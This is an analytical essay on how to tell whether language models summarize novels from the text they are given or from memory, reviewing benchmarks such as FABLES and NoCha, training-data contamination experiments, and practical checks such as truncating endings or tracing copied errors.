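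A model can give a wrong answer because the researcher altered the text inconsistently. In the Grimms' version, a servant called Heinrich, who had three iron bands put around his heart when his master became a frog, arrives the next morning to drive the prince home. If the researcher leaves this scene in, the altered tale has a frog who hops away at night and a prince who leaves in a carriage the next day. A model that had never encountered the tale could reasonably conclude that the frog had turned into the prince. The title also suggests that the frog is really a king.

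A model may correct the new ending as if it were a mistake in the user's copy. Telling the model that the change is deliberate and that it should answer only from the supplied text makes this less likely.

The grader can also introduce errors. In the study of Czech and Slovak facts, the effect measured with one AI judge was three to four times as large as the effect measured with the judge that the researchers preferred for its agreement with people. A judge that has memorized the Grimms' version but isn't given the altered text might mark "still a frog" as wrong.

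To distinguish recall from a badly made edit, the researcher could write an unfamiliar tale with the same structure and the same kind of surprise ending, such as one about a talking heron who never becomes a duke. If the model turns the heron into a duke, the cause is probably the edit or an expectation about how fairy tales end. If it handles the heron tale correctly but still turns the frog into a prince, recall is the more likely explanation.

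## Tests on texts the model cannot have seen

A model can't have memorized a text that wasn't in its training data. Researchers can therefore test it on a book published after its training cutoff or on an unpublished story. If the model summarizes such a text well, it almost certainly drew on the text it was given rather than on memory.

A score on new books is a good measure of how well a model handles unfamiliar text. To measure how much recall raises scores on famous books, researchers also need a score for famous books on the same task, and some reason to think the two sets are about equally difficult. There is decent evidence on how models handle new books, but much less on how large an advantage they have with famous ones.

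### OpenAI's test on the popular books of 2020

Wu and colleagues ran an early test of this kind for OpenAI in 2021. They took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads and had two people read each book and write their own summaries. The readers then rated the models' summaries, and each other's, from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of the models' summaries were better.

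The ratings were fairly low. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, so roughly four in five scored 4 or less. The average was well below that of the human summaries. According to Wu and colleagues, the summaries contained important events but often left out important details, and many read like a list of events.

The summary of Obama's memoir at the front of their paper gives a better impression because it is the highest-rated of six. If each summary had a 20% chance of scoring at least 5 and the scores were independent, the chance that the best of six would score at least 5 would be 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. Scores for the same book probably aren't independent, so the chance may be lower, but picking the best of several can still make an unusual result look typical.

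All 40 books were new to the model, so the ratings don't show how much better it would have done on books it had seen. The human summaries are still a useful standard, because a book that is hard to summarize should lower their ratings too. The gap between the human and model ratings is therefore a fairer measure than the model's rating alone.

### Summaries of new novels

By 2023, BookSum, the usual benchmark for book summaries, was badly contaminated. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the first few words of BookSum reference summaries, and it completed several of them. They therefore collected 100 books published in the previous year. They found no summaries of these books online, only reviews that avoided spoilers.

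*BooookScore* measures whether a summary is coherent, not whether it is accurate. Four proofreaders who had not read the books marked anything confusing in GPT-4's summaries. One asked how a mother and son could marry. A model that invented a clear and consistent plot would do well on this test, so a high score is poor evidence that the model understood the book.

*FABLES*, by Kim and colleagues, is more informative because its judges had read the books. GPT-4 split each summary into claims, and a reader checked every claim against the text. The study covers 3,158 claims about 26 books from 2023 and 2024.

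| Model | Accurate | Partly supported | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Mixtral | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% |

(The readers couldn't verify the remaining claims.)

Summaries by Claude 3 Opus contained about 23 claims on average, of which about two were at least partly wrong. Summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo contained nearly six such wrong claims. The result for Claude 3 Opus is good evidence that a model could summarize a novel fairly accurately in early 2024 without having memorized it.

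The table is less useful for ranking the models. Claude 3 Opus received up to 180,000 tokens at a time, enough for most of the books in full, while GPT-4 received 2,048 and had to merge many short summaries. Claude 3 Opus also failed to produce a final summary for two of the books, and its figures exclude those two.

A summary can also be poor even if every sentence is accurate. The readers often complained that the models left out important events, and Kim and colleagues found that even the best models gave too much space to the ends of books. Recall of study guides, which cover the whole plot, could hide these weaknesses in a summary of a famous novel.

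### Stories that nobody has published

A recent novel may have reviews, publicity and online fan discussion. To avoid such material, *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used 25 short stories that nine writers had never put online. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B summarized the stories, none longer than 9,900 tokens, and the writers judged the summaries of their own work.

Each of the three models got something wrong in more than half of its summaries. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 wrote excellent summaries about half the time, but all the models had trouble with subtext and unreliable narrators. These results may look much worse than those for Claude 3 Opus in *FABLES* because this study counts summaries with any error, while *FABLES* counts individual faulty claims. Claude 3 Opus made about two faulty claims per summary, so many of its summaries must also have contained a mistake.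 Writers also know what they meant, so they may notice misreadings that an ordinary reader would miss.

Subbiah and colleagues also checked whether the stories were unfamiliar by measuring their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the average (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to each actual next token. A small Llama 2 model had a perplexity of 1.3 on the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, or an average probability of about 77% per token. On the unpublished stories, its perplexity ranged from 9.2 to 21.6, or average probabilities from about 11% down to 5%.

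This large difference is strong evidence that the model had not memorized the stories. It doesn't show that they were unpublished, since an obscure published story would probably give similar numbers. The researchers relied on the writers to establish that the stories were unpublished.

Even so, the study doesn't show how much recall helps with summaries. It includes no published stories for comparison, and a short story in the style of a modern writing program may be harder to summarize than a chapter of Austen.

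### True and false claims about new novels

Summaries are expensive to grade, so *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) used claims that are either true or false. Its dataset, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books. Of the books, 33 came out in 2023, 30 in 2024, and four are classics: *The Great Gatsby*, *Little Women*, *Anne of Green Gables* and *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*.

People who had read the books wrote pairs of claims, one true and one false, about the same event or character. The model judges each claim separately, with the whole book in its prompt. One pair concerns Robert Jackson Bennett's *The Tainted Cup*, in which a character called Nusis examines what appears to be a key to a portal. The true claim is that she can't work out what kind of portal it opens, and the false one is that she can. To judge both correctly, a model has to connect her failure with the later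 discovery that the object is actually a cure for a poison.

The model gets credit only if it judges both claims correctly. Random guessing would succeed on 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, of the pairs. A model that called everything true would judge half of the claims correctly but get credit for no pairs.

GPT-4o did best, with 55.8% of the pairs it could process. Claude 3 Opus scored 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 48.1%, while every open-weight model scored below 25%. Human readers agreed with the original label on 97.4% of the 152 claims they checked, compared with GPT-4o's score of 76.7% on single claims. On pairs, the readers scored between 95% and 97%, depending on whether their four disagreements fell in four pairs or two.

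Even these scores may overstate how well the models understood the books. For seven books they had read, three of the researchers checked the models' explanations for claims the models had judged correctly. They found mistakes in 15 of GPT-4o's 69 explanations and 27 of GPT-4 Turbo's 60.

NoCha is also much harder than finding an inserted sentence. *One Thousand and One Pairs* cites an earlier test in which GPT-4 Turbo found every sentence hidden in a long text. A later version of the same model scored 40.2% on NoCha. So a model that could find Anthropic's software engineer in *Gatsby* might still have failed most questions about a new novel.

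These scores are from 2024, and current models probably do much better. *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models* reports that the NoCha team added 164 pairs about 13 more books in November 2024 and plans to keep testing new models. It is unclear how close the best current models are to human readers on these pairs.

A related benchmark, Fiction.liveBench, has 36 questions about 30 stories from Fiction.live, a website where people share their writing. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, includes it among its benchmarks. The stories are less famous than *Gatsby*, so a model is less likely to have memorized them, but anything on a public website could be in the training data. Using obscure stories therefore protects against recall less well than using texts published after the training cutoff.

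### Whether models did better on the classics

NoCha includes new books and four classics that the models had almost certainly seen in training. If recall helped, models should have done better on the classics than on the new books. The table gives the share of pairs each of the stronger models judged correctly.

| Model | Classics | Books from 2023 | Books from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% (11 of 15) | 56.7% | 53.5% |
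| GPT-4 Turbo | 66.7% (10 of 15) | 39.5% | 39.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50.0% (24 of 48) | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.9% (11 of 48) | 41.9% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.9% (23 of 48) | 45.7% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 31.2% (15 of 48) | 37.4% | 30.7% |

GPT-4o scored about 20 points higher on the classics than on books from 2024, but this gap is only weak evidence of recall. *Gatsby* was the only classic that fit into its context window, and the model got 11 of the 15 pairs about it right. The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from roughly 48% to 89%, so GPT-4o's true rate on such pairs could easily be the same as its 53.5% on books from 2024. Results from one novel are also little guide to how the model would do on other classics.

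Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern, scoring 22.9% on the classics, slightly below chance, and 42.0% on books from 2024. The confidence interval for its score on the classics (11 out of 48) runs from about 13% to 37%, so this difference is harder to attribute to luck than GPT-4o's. The claims about the classics probably happened to be hard for that model, since training on a book is unlikely to make a model worse at answering questions about it.

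Genre may account for GPT-4o's result. On fiction set in the real world before the Second World War, it judged 26 of 37 pairs correctly, or 70%. If that group includes *Gatsby*, GPT-4o got 15 of the other 22 right, or 68%. Either way, its score on new historical fiction was close to its score on *Gatsby*. By the same calculation, GPT-4 Turbo did slightly better on the new historical books (70% or 73%) than on *Gatsby* (67%). These samples are small too, but the results suggest that *Gatsby* was easier for reasons other than its fame.

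The researchers also pooled the results of all six models and allowed for differences between pairs and between the people who wrote them. The odds of a correct answer were 1.17 times as high for new books as for classics, with 95% intervals from about 0.6 to 2.2. NoCha therefore shows no consistent advantage for classics, although a substantial advantage for either group of books would also fit the data.

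### Why knowing the plot may not help

Knowing a novel's plot may not help much on this kind of test. Two invented pairs of claims about *Gatsby* illustrate why. In the first, the true claim is that Daisy is driving the car that kills Myrtle, and the false claim is that Gatsby is driving. Any study guide gives the answer. In the second, the true claim is that Gatsby sends a man to cut Nick's grass before Daisy comes to tea, and the false claim is that Nick cuts it himself. To answer the second, a model would have to find the passage or have memorized it.

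The instructions for NoCha favored claims of the second sort. They called for false claims that contained some truth and were hard to check, and discouraged simply swapping one name for another. Their example is the false claim that a woman marries one man "despite" her romantic ties with another, when the romance began after the wedding. A short plot summary might mention both relationships without making the order clear.

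Length may matter more than familiarity. In another experiment, the researchers gave models either a whole collection of short pieces or only the piece that a claim was about. Claude 3 Opus judged 64% of the pairs correctly with the single piece but only 38% with the whole collection. If a model often fails to find the relevant passage in a long prompt, a vague memory of the plot won't make up for it.

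Inaccurate memories could even lower the score. One of the people who wrote claims about *Gatsby* confused parts of the novel with parts of a film, and a model that learned about the book from reviews and discussions could make similar mistakes. It is unclear whether this contributed to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low score on the classics. That model also tended to reject claims in general, judging 84% of the false ones correctly but only 55% of the true ones.

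Recall may still help models write summaries even though NoCha showed no advantage, since it is likely to help far more with the plot of *Gatsby* than with a question about the lawn.

### What makes old and new books hard to compare

The main objection to comparing books by date is that old and new books differ in many ways besides whether a model has seen them. The newer books in *BooookScore* average 190,000 tokens, against 112,000 for BookSum, so a model might do worse on them because they are longer. Genre also matters. On NoCha, GPT-4o scored 59% on contemporary fiction but 44% on fantasy and other speculative fiction. A lower score on a set of new novels with a lot of fantasy could therefore be mistaken for evidence that a model had relied on recall for the classics.

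Differences in difficulty can also hide an effect of recall. Suppose older prose is harder for a model to follow, but remembering the plot makes up for it. The model would get similar scores on old and new books, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that recall made no difference.

Refusals can also distort the comparison. The two Gemini models refused to judge nearly half of the claims in NoCha, probably because of copyright. Their scores therefore cover only the books they accepted, which may not be typical of the rest.

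Training cutoffs are another source of uncertainty. *One Thousand and One Pairs* treats books from 2023 as possibly in the models' training data and those from 2024 as probably not, so the comparison between the two years is imprecise. The date a website added a text can be even less reliable. *Memorization* includes two books that Project Gutenberg added after Llama 3.1's cutoff in December 2023. Further training as an assistant generally made the model reproduce less of each book, but it reproduced more of these two. The paper suggests that the further training may have exposed the model to more of the newer data. But Project Gutenberg mostly publishes old books, so copies could have been elsewhere online for years.

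Training data can also include information about a book without including the book itself. One model-generated claim in *FABLES* wrongly calls Hannah Grace's *Wildfire* the first book in the Icebreaker series. It is the second, and the reader who checked the claim noted that the novel doesn't give this information. The series name may have come from the training data. However, the researchers left in the front and back matter, where publishers often list an author's other books, so the model may have taken the name from there and guessed the order.

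Prequels are a bigger problem. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping* (2025) is about the Hunger Games that Haymitch Abernathy won as a teenager. Collins had already described in *Catching Fire* (2009) how he won. A model trained before 2025 could therefore describe the new novel's climax in some detail, even though it couldn't have memorized any of its text.

### How quickly a new text becomes old

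A new book is a safe test only until models might have been trained on it. The current Claude models have a training cutoff of June 2026, so every book in NoCha, *FABLES* and *BooookScore* could be in their training data. As of December 2026, only novels from about the last six months are certain to be new to them. Reading an average novel takes at least eight to ten hours, according to *One Thousand and One Pairs*, and researchers need time to find readers and check their work, so the next generation of models may be out before a study is finished.

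Publishing a study's data can make its test go out of date sooner. Kim and colleagues released all of their summaries along with the readers' corrections, so a later model could have trained on detailed summaries of the 26 books with the mistakes marked. The release is useful for other researchers, but it makes *FABLES* a poor test of newer models.

NoCha keeps most of its claims private and has published only a sample about the classics. This protects the answers, but models can still encounter the novels in training. Outsiders also can't check the private claims for errors.

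Testing older models avoids some of these problems. The novels that Yang and Jin collected will always be new to the models they tested, but the results apply less and less to the models people use. Unpublished stories remain usable as tests for longer, provided that the companies running the models don't keep them. Subbiah and colleagues used the available forms and settings to ask the companies not to train on the stories, and warned the writers about the risk.

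### Fairer comparisons

The most direct way to measure the effect of recall on summaries would be to have the same models summarize old and new novels, and the same kind of judges grade them. Existing studies provide much of the design. *Attention Flows* (2026) collected 5,400 summaries by having nine models summarize 150 novels, with and without the full text and with and without Wikipedia's instructions for writing summaries. It left the text out of some prompts to test for memorization, because out-of-copyright novels are likely to be in the training data. Fu and colleagues used only classics. Repeating either study with recent novels added would show whether models write worse summaries when they have less to recall.

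The new novels should resemble the old ones as closely as possible. Cooper and colleagues did this for their study of memorized wording by choosing four pairs of books, each pair by the same author, with one book from Llama 3.1's training data and one from after its cutoff:

| Author | Book in the training data | Book from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Dan Brown | *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* |
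| Suzanne Collins | *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* |
| Ta-Nehisi Coates | *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* |
| Joseph Finder | *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* |

Matching books by author should remove many differences in style and difficulty. Brown's two books come from one series, as do Collins's, which makes each pair more alike but also means that a model's training data already includes some of the characters in the new book. Finder's two thrillers are not in a series, so they may be a better pair for testing summaries, even if their difficulty differs more. Four pairs would also be too few to detect anything but a large effect.

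Researchers could also test two models on the same set of old and new books, one model trained before the new books came out and one trained after. Suppose the earlier model scores 80% on the old books and 70% on the new ones, while the later model scores 88% and 84%. The gap between old and new books has shrunk from 10 points to 4. Both models were tested on the same books, so the books' difficulty alone can't explain the change. The 6-point difference is a rough estimate of how much exposure to the new books helped the later model.

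That estimate would be too high if the later model had improved most at the kind of reading the new books require. It could also be misleading if both of the later model's scores were close to the maximum, because the gap would then shrink even if exposure made no difference.

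## Experiments that control what a model was trained on

A trained model has learned from both the text of a famous novel and writing about it. If it does better on that novel than on an obscure one, the cause could be the copies of the text, the writing about it, or that the novel is easier to follow. Comparing books by the same author helps only with the last explanation. In one same-author pair that Cooper and colleagues compared, Llama 3.1 had probably trained on twenty years of writing about *The Da Vinci Code* but almost none about *The Secret of Secrets*.

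Researchers can isolate the effect of exposure only by varying whether a model trained on a text and keeping everything else the same. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on Haruki Murakami's novels, had them reproduce books by other authors, and concluded that the models must have stored those books in their original training. Cooper objects that this varied only the fine-tuning, and that a proper control would vary whether the original training data contained the book being tested. In another of their controls, GPT-4o fine-tuned on synthetic stories reproduced 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale* by their measure. They treated this as close to zero, but Cooper points out that the same figure can't be negligible in a control and evidence of memorization elsewhere.

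### A natural experiment with pirated books

Outsiders can't retrain commercial models, but they can look for a factor that affected which books the models were trained on and had little to do with the books themselves. *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) uses the publication dates of the books in Books3. Almost 80% of the collection dates from 2000 to 2019, nearly 14% comes from 2013 and 2014 alone, and the number of books falls sharply after 2018. Jia and Nagaraj think this pattern reflects when the pirate library behind Books3 was most active.

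Their method treats the year of publication as an instrumental variable, one that changes exposure but should affect the outcome in no other way. Suppose 80% of the books from one year are in Books3 and 30% of those from another, and a model scores 12% on the first group and 11% on the second. Membership differs by 50 percentage points and the score by 1 point, so being in Books3 raises the score by an estimated 1 / 0.5 = 2 points. Comparing members with non-members directly would be less reliable, because the people who uploaded the books may have favored popular ones.

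The sample had 12,916 books, of which 6,349 were in Books3. Jia and Nagaraj gave six models a name cloze with up to 100 passages per book. They removed the names of places and organizations as well as characters. The table gives their estimates, with 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors.

| Model | Average score | Gain from Books3, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
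| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 | 1.5 to 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | 1.3 | 0.3 to 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 1.1 | 0.1 to 2.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.0 | 0.1 to 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.4 |

Jia and Nagaraj describe the gain for the GPT models as 21–23%, but this is relative to a low average. The gain amounts to two or three more names per hundred passages.

The gain was larger for books with few Goodreads reviews than for popular ones. Jia and Nagaraj suggest that a model can learn about a popular book from summaries and reviews, so the full text adds less. That is plausible, but they estimated a negative effect for books with more than 1,000 reviews, which they call puzzling. It is hard to see why training on a novel would make a model worse at supplying names from it.

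The negative result may instead reflect other ways that publication year affects scores. The sample includes centuries-old books from years that contribute almost nothing to Books3. The popular ones are classics, which are well covered in other training data. Popular books from low-share years would then have high scores, and the method would wrongly attribute the difference to Books3. Books from 2022 and 2023 may also have been too new for some models' training data to include much about them.

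The estimates also depend on the method, more for some models than others. A simpler comparison of books from 2011–2020 with all other books gives 3.1 points for Llama 70B and 1.1 for Llama 8B, well above the figures in the table, but nearly the same figure as before for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Jia and Nagaraj took the text of every book, including those outside Books3, from LibGen, another pirate library. If a company trained its model on LibGen too, the training data also included the comparison books, and the estimate for that model is too low.

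*Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, a post on Matthew Sag's website, makes a more basic objection. Jia and Nagaraj present the name cloze as a measure of a model's performance, but it measures recall of particular passages, and a model that fills in more names isn't necessarily better at summarizing. The objection is right, and Jia and Nagaraj themselves call the test narrow. Their study is decent evidence that training on a book's text leaves a trace in commercial models, but it doesn't show that the trace improves a long answer.

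### How many copies it takes

Researchers who train their own models can choose at random which texts to include. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on the same web text but inserted extra passages into the data for one model in each pair. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion weights and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The insertions included 1,000-character passages from Project Gutenberg books, invented biographies and test questions. The researchers randomly assigned each insertion to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so the passages with many copies were not more famous or easier than the others. They also removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the insertions.

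The table covers passages from little-read Gutenberg books and models trained on 500 billion tokens. It gives the chance that a model predicts a randomly chosen inserted passage better than a randomly chosen one that was not inserted. A model with no memory of the passages should score about 50%.

| Copies | 1B model | 8B model | 8B model trained without the insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0% | 53.9% | 52.2% |
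| 4 | 50.4% | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| 16 | 55.2% | 73.2% | 49.5% |
| 64 | 73.0% | 99.6% | 54.0% |
| 256 | 99.9% | 100% | 54.5% |

The last column shows how much the figures vary by chance. One copy made no clear difference to either model. Sixteen copies had an obvious effect on the 8B model, but it took 64 to have one on the 1B model.

A model needs more copies of a passage to reproduce it exactly than to predict it better. The 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens predicted recent Wikipedia passages measurably better after 4 copies, but it reproduced their exact wording more often only from 16 copies on. A 1B model had forgotten the passages by the end of training if all the copies came in the first quarter. It memorized more when the copies came in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout.

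Wei and colleagues found that 1B models did not memorize passages from popular books noticeably more easily than passages from less popular ones, and that 8B models did so only slightly more easily. They had expected popular books to be easier to memorize because the web contains more discussion of them. So when the number of copies is the same, a book's fame seems to have little effect on how well a model memorizes its wording. This suggests that Llama 3.1 70B memorized so much more of *Harry Potter* than of *Sandman Slim* mainly because its training data contained more copies or quotations of *Harry Potter*. The experiment doesn't rule out a larger effect of fame in bigger models, which train on far more discussion of each book.

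### Whether retellings help as much as the original

Knowledge of a book's plot doesn't show that a model memorized the text, because the plot could come from a study guide. In the experiment with invented events, Kirchenbauer and colleagues used documents in five styles. They tested memorized wording by having models complete the last 50 tokens of a document. They tested knowledge of the facts with four-option questions, leaving out any that GPT-4o could answer without the document.

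The models learned facts before they learned wording. Their scores on the questions rose within about 500 training steps, when they had seen each document fewer than five times and the strongest models had not yet memorized all the endings. When the researchers left out every news article, or every blog post, training on the remaining styles improved the model's predictions of the answers about as much as training on all five. A model can therefore learn a story from one kind of document and use it in another format.

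Too much repetition could explain the poor results from training on lists of facts as well as too little variety could. The training set had only about 66 lists, and the invented material always made up 5% of each batch, so the model went through the lists far more often than it went through the longer documents. In trial runs where invented material made up 50% or 100% of the batch, the researchers saw only word-for-word memorization.

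Wei and colleagues separated wording from content more cleanly by training some models on exact copies of biographies and others on copies that were each phrased differently. When the prompt contained all of a biography but one detail, the 8B model trained on exact copies picked the missing detail from a list 100% of the time, compared with 89% for the one trained on paraphrases. When the prompt gave only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better, at least for biographies with many copies. Asking for a summary of *Pride and Prejudice* by title is much closer to giving only a name, so many different retellings may help a model write a closed-book summary more than many copies of the novel would.

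Wei and colleagues also paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, but models trained on the paraphrases did no better than chance on the original questions. However, an 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary web text scored only 28%, where guessing gives 25%, so it may have been too weak to benefit.

In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experiment to training a model on a famous book and the large literature about it. They tried to teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 articles and short books, which averaged about 5,000 tokens each. Further training on the texts themselves didn't work, and adding more paraphrases soon stopped helping. They then had GPT-4 Turbo list the people, places and ideas in each text and write about how these were related, two or three at a time. This produced 455 million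 tokens, about 350 times the length of the originals.

After training on this material, the model answered questions about the texts without having them in the prompt. Its accuracy rose by 80% of the gain it would have made by looking up the texts during the test. With some further training in following instructions, it could also summarize a text from its title and author. Commentary on *Pride and Prejudice* may well run to 350 times the novel's length, or about 42 million words, though few novels have inspired that much.

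### Whether the gain reaches long answers

All of these tests are closed-book, and most have short answers. Translation is closer to a demonstration of long-form output, because the model gets the source text in its prompt and has to write out its answer. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) added 1, 10 or 100 copies of translation tests to the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

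When the training data contained each source text together with its translation, translation scores rose by up to 30 points for the 8B model and about 9 for the 1B model. The average gain was up to 26 points smaller on the following year's tests, which the models had not seen, so they had not become much better translators. Training on only the source texts or only the translations made little consistent difference.

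By analogy, a model that has seen a novel together with a benchmark's reference summary, as may have happened with BookSum, should gain much more on that benchmark than one that has seen only the novel. The analogy is loose, though, because a summary usually names the book, so a model can connect the two even if they appear in separate documents. Kocyigit and colleagues tested a similar case by inserting each source text and its translation separately, which inflated scores more than the translation alone did but less than presenting them as a pair.

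Longer answers are harder for a model to recite from memory. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models with 34 million to 344 million weights on web text plus up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. With 10 copies or fewer, the models solved almost none of the problems. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. But when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero, so the models had memorized the solutions without learning how to solve the problems.

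Schaeffer and colleagues measured the loss at each token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct one, and found that it usually followed a simple curve:

L(t) ≈ E + A × t^(−α)

Here t is the token's position in the solution. The second term shrinks as the model gets further in and has more of the memorized text to go on, while E never goes away. Adding up the losses gives the chance of reciting all T tokens:

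P(T) ≈ exp[−E(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α)]

What happens to long answers depends on E and α:

- If E is 0.01, the model can never be more than about 99% sure of a token, and its chance of reciting 1,000 tokens is below 0.005%.
- If E is close to zero but α is 1 or less, the chance falls more slowly. With A = 0.1 and α = 0.5, it is about 17% for 100 tokens and 0.2% for 1,000.
- If E is close to zero and α is above 1, the chance levels off. With A = 1 and α = 1.5, it stays above 13% however long the answer is.

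Models trained on many copies could reproduce long solutions only at low temperatures, where they chose words with little randomness. For the largest model trained on 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. At low temperatures, solution length had little effect on the accuracy of heavily contaminated models.

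This makes it unlikely that a model would recite a long study-guide summary at an ordinary sampling temperature unless it had seen the summary very many times. This is much weaker evidence about summaries that a model writes in its own words, because sampling an unexpected word doesn't stop the model from remembering that Lydia elopes in *Pride and Prejudice*.

### What could change with the largest models

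Larger models need fewer copies to memorize a text. This was true of the passages in Hubble, and the average gain from paired translations was about 2.5 times as large for the 8B model as for the 1B model. The largest commercial models might therefore need very few copies.

But they also train on much more data, which has the opposite effect. In Hubble, models trained on 500 billion tokens generally memorized a text less strongly than models trained on 100 billion and given the same number of copies. Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model trained on about 7 billion tokens, so 100 copies of the test made up roughly 2% of its training data. Llama 3.1 trained on about 15 trillion, and the test would need more than 200,000 copies to make up the same share. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger at that scale, although Llama 3.1 70B's memory of *Harry Potter* shows that a model can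 still memorize a book when it trains on that much data.

Later training can also weaken memorization. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained their models further on MATH's practice problems, the models that had been trained on more than 10 copies of the test became worse at predicting its solutions. A company's released assistant may therefore reproduce less memorized text than the raw model it was built from.

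As in Singh's experiment, the small models could succeed on MATH almost only through recall. Recall probably adds less when a model can already do the task. The translation results partly fit this, since contamination helped more when translating out of English, where the models were weaker. However, the models still needed some ability in a language to benefit. For Achinese, Wolof and Yoruba, which the researchers had otherwise deliberately left out of the training data, scores stayed below 2 BLEU points even with 100 copies of the test.

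Each of these experiments also used few training runs. Schaeffer and colleagues trained one model for each combination of size and number of copies, and Kocyigit and colleagues used a single ordering of the data. Small differences between conditions could therefore be due to chance.

No one seems to have trained two models, one with a whole novel in its training data and one without, and compared the summaries they write when the prompt contains the full text. Hubble's models couldn't take a whole novel in the prompt because they trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, about the length of a short chapter. Training an 8B model on 100 billion tokens took Wei and colleagues 7,620 GPU-hours, so a university could probably afford to train two. Training models with a context window long enough for a novel and enough skill to summarize it well would cost considerably more.

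## Detecting recall in a single output

Most readers of an impressive summary can't retrain the model that wrote it. They have a single output and want to know how much of it came from the book in the prompt. Some checks need only the output and the book, while others need reference summaries, the training data or the model's token probabilities.

### Details that the supplied text lacks

The simplest check is to look for details in the output that aren't in the supplied text. In L. Frank Baum's *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, Dorothy wears silver shoes, which the 1939 film changed to ruby slippers. If a model receives the full novel and its summary mentions ruby slippers, that detail almost certainly came from training.

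A detail that isn't in the text may also be an invention. If the summary gave Dorothy green boots, that would be a mistake but no reason to suspect recall, because no well-known version of the story has them. The reader should also search the whole file, not just the story, because a modern edition may have an introduction that discusses the film.

This check works only where the supplied text differs from other versions. Most of what a model has memorized about a famous novel is correct, so the model could pass by writing an accurate summary entirely from memory.

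### Cutting off the ending

A reader who can rerun the model can remove the end of the book, so that the prompt differs from the text the model may have memorized. Suppose the prompt contains only the first seven of the nine chapters of *The Great Gatsby*. At the end of chapter seven, Myrtle Wilson is dead and Gatsby is keeping watch outside Daisy's house. In the omitted chapter eight, Myrtle's husband shoots Gatsby in his swimming pool.

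If the summary includes the shooting, the model recalled it. If it says only that the affair ends in tragedy, the model may have guessed, since the first seven chapters contain plenty of hints. The best evidence of recall is therefore a detail nobody could predict, such as the pool. If the summary stops outside Daisy's house, as the supplied chapters do, the model did not add the ending from memory, but it may still have used its memory of those chapters to decide what was important.

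As with an altered ending, the prompt should tell the model to use only the supplied text. Otherwise the model may add the missing chapters to be helpful, which shows that it can recall them but is weak evidence that it relies on memory when it has the whole book. The reader should also turn off web search and remove any introduction that reveals the ending.

Truncation can also happen by accident when a book is too long for the context window. *NexusSum* (Kim and Kim, 2025) presents a system that summarizes long stories piece by piece, and includes the system's summary of Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility* along with one that Mistral Large wrote without the system. The novel is about 160,000 tokens long and Mistral Large's window holds 128,000, so the model probably never received the last fifth.

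Mistral Large's summary leaves out Elinor's marriage to Edward Ferrars, which comes near the end and would be in any study guide. This suggests that the model wasn't relying heavily on a remembered plot. But the summary also says that Marianne eventually accepts Colonel Brandon, which happens only in the last chapter. That could be recall, but it could equally be a guess, because other characters start predicting the match soon after the two meet.

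### What mistakes reveal

A mistake helps show whether a model was reading a text or remembering it if the two are unlikely to produce the same mistake. Many mistakes don't meet this condition. For example, Mistral Large's summary puts Marianne's illness before her stay in London, but in the novel she falls seriously ill afterwards. Either careless reading or a vague memory could cause this mistake.

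Mistakes copied from a particular source are much more informative. In BookSum's reference summary of *Sense and Sensibility*, Willoughby is to marry "Lady Grey", but in the novel she is Miss Grey. The summary also mentions a picnic at Delaford, Colonel Brandon's own estate, but the outing in the novel was to Whitwell. If a model with the full novel in its prompt wrote "Lady Grey", it would very likely have learned this from the reference summary or a copy of it. Neither of the summaries that Kim and Kim print names the bride or the location of the outing, so the absence of these mistakes is not evidence for or against recall.

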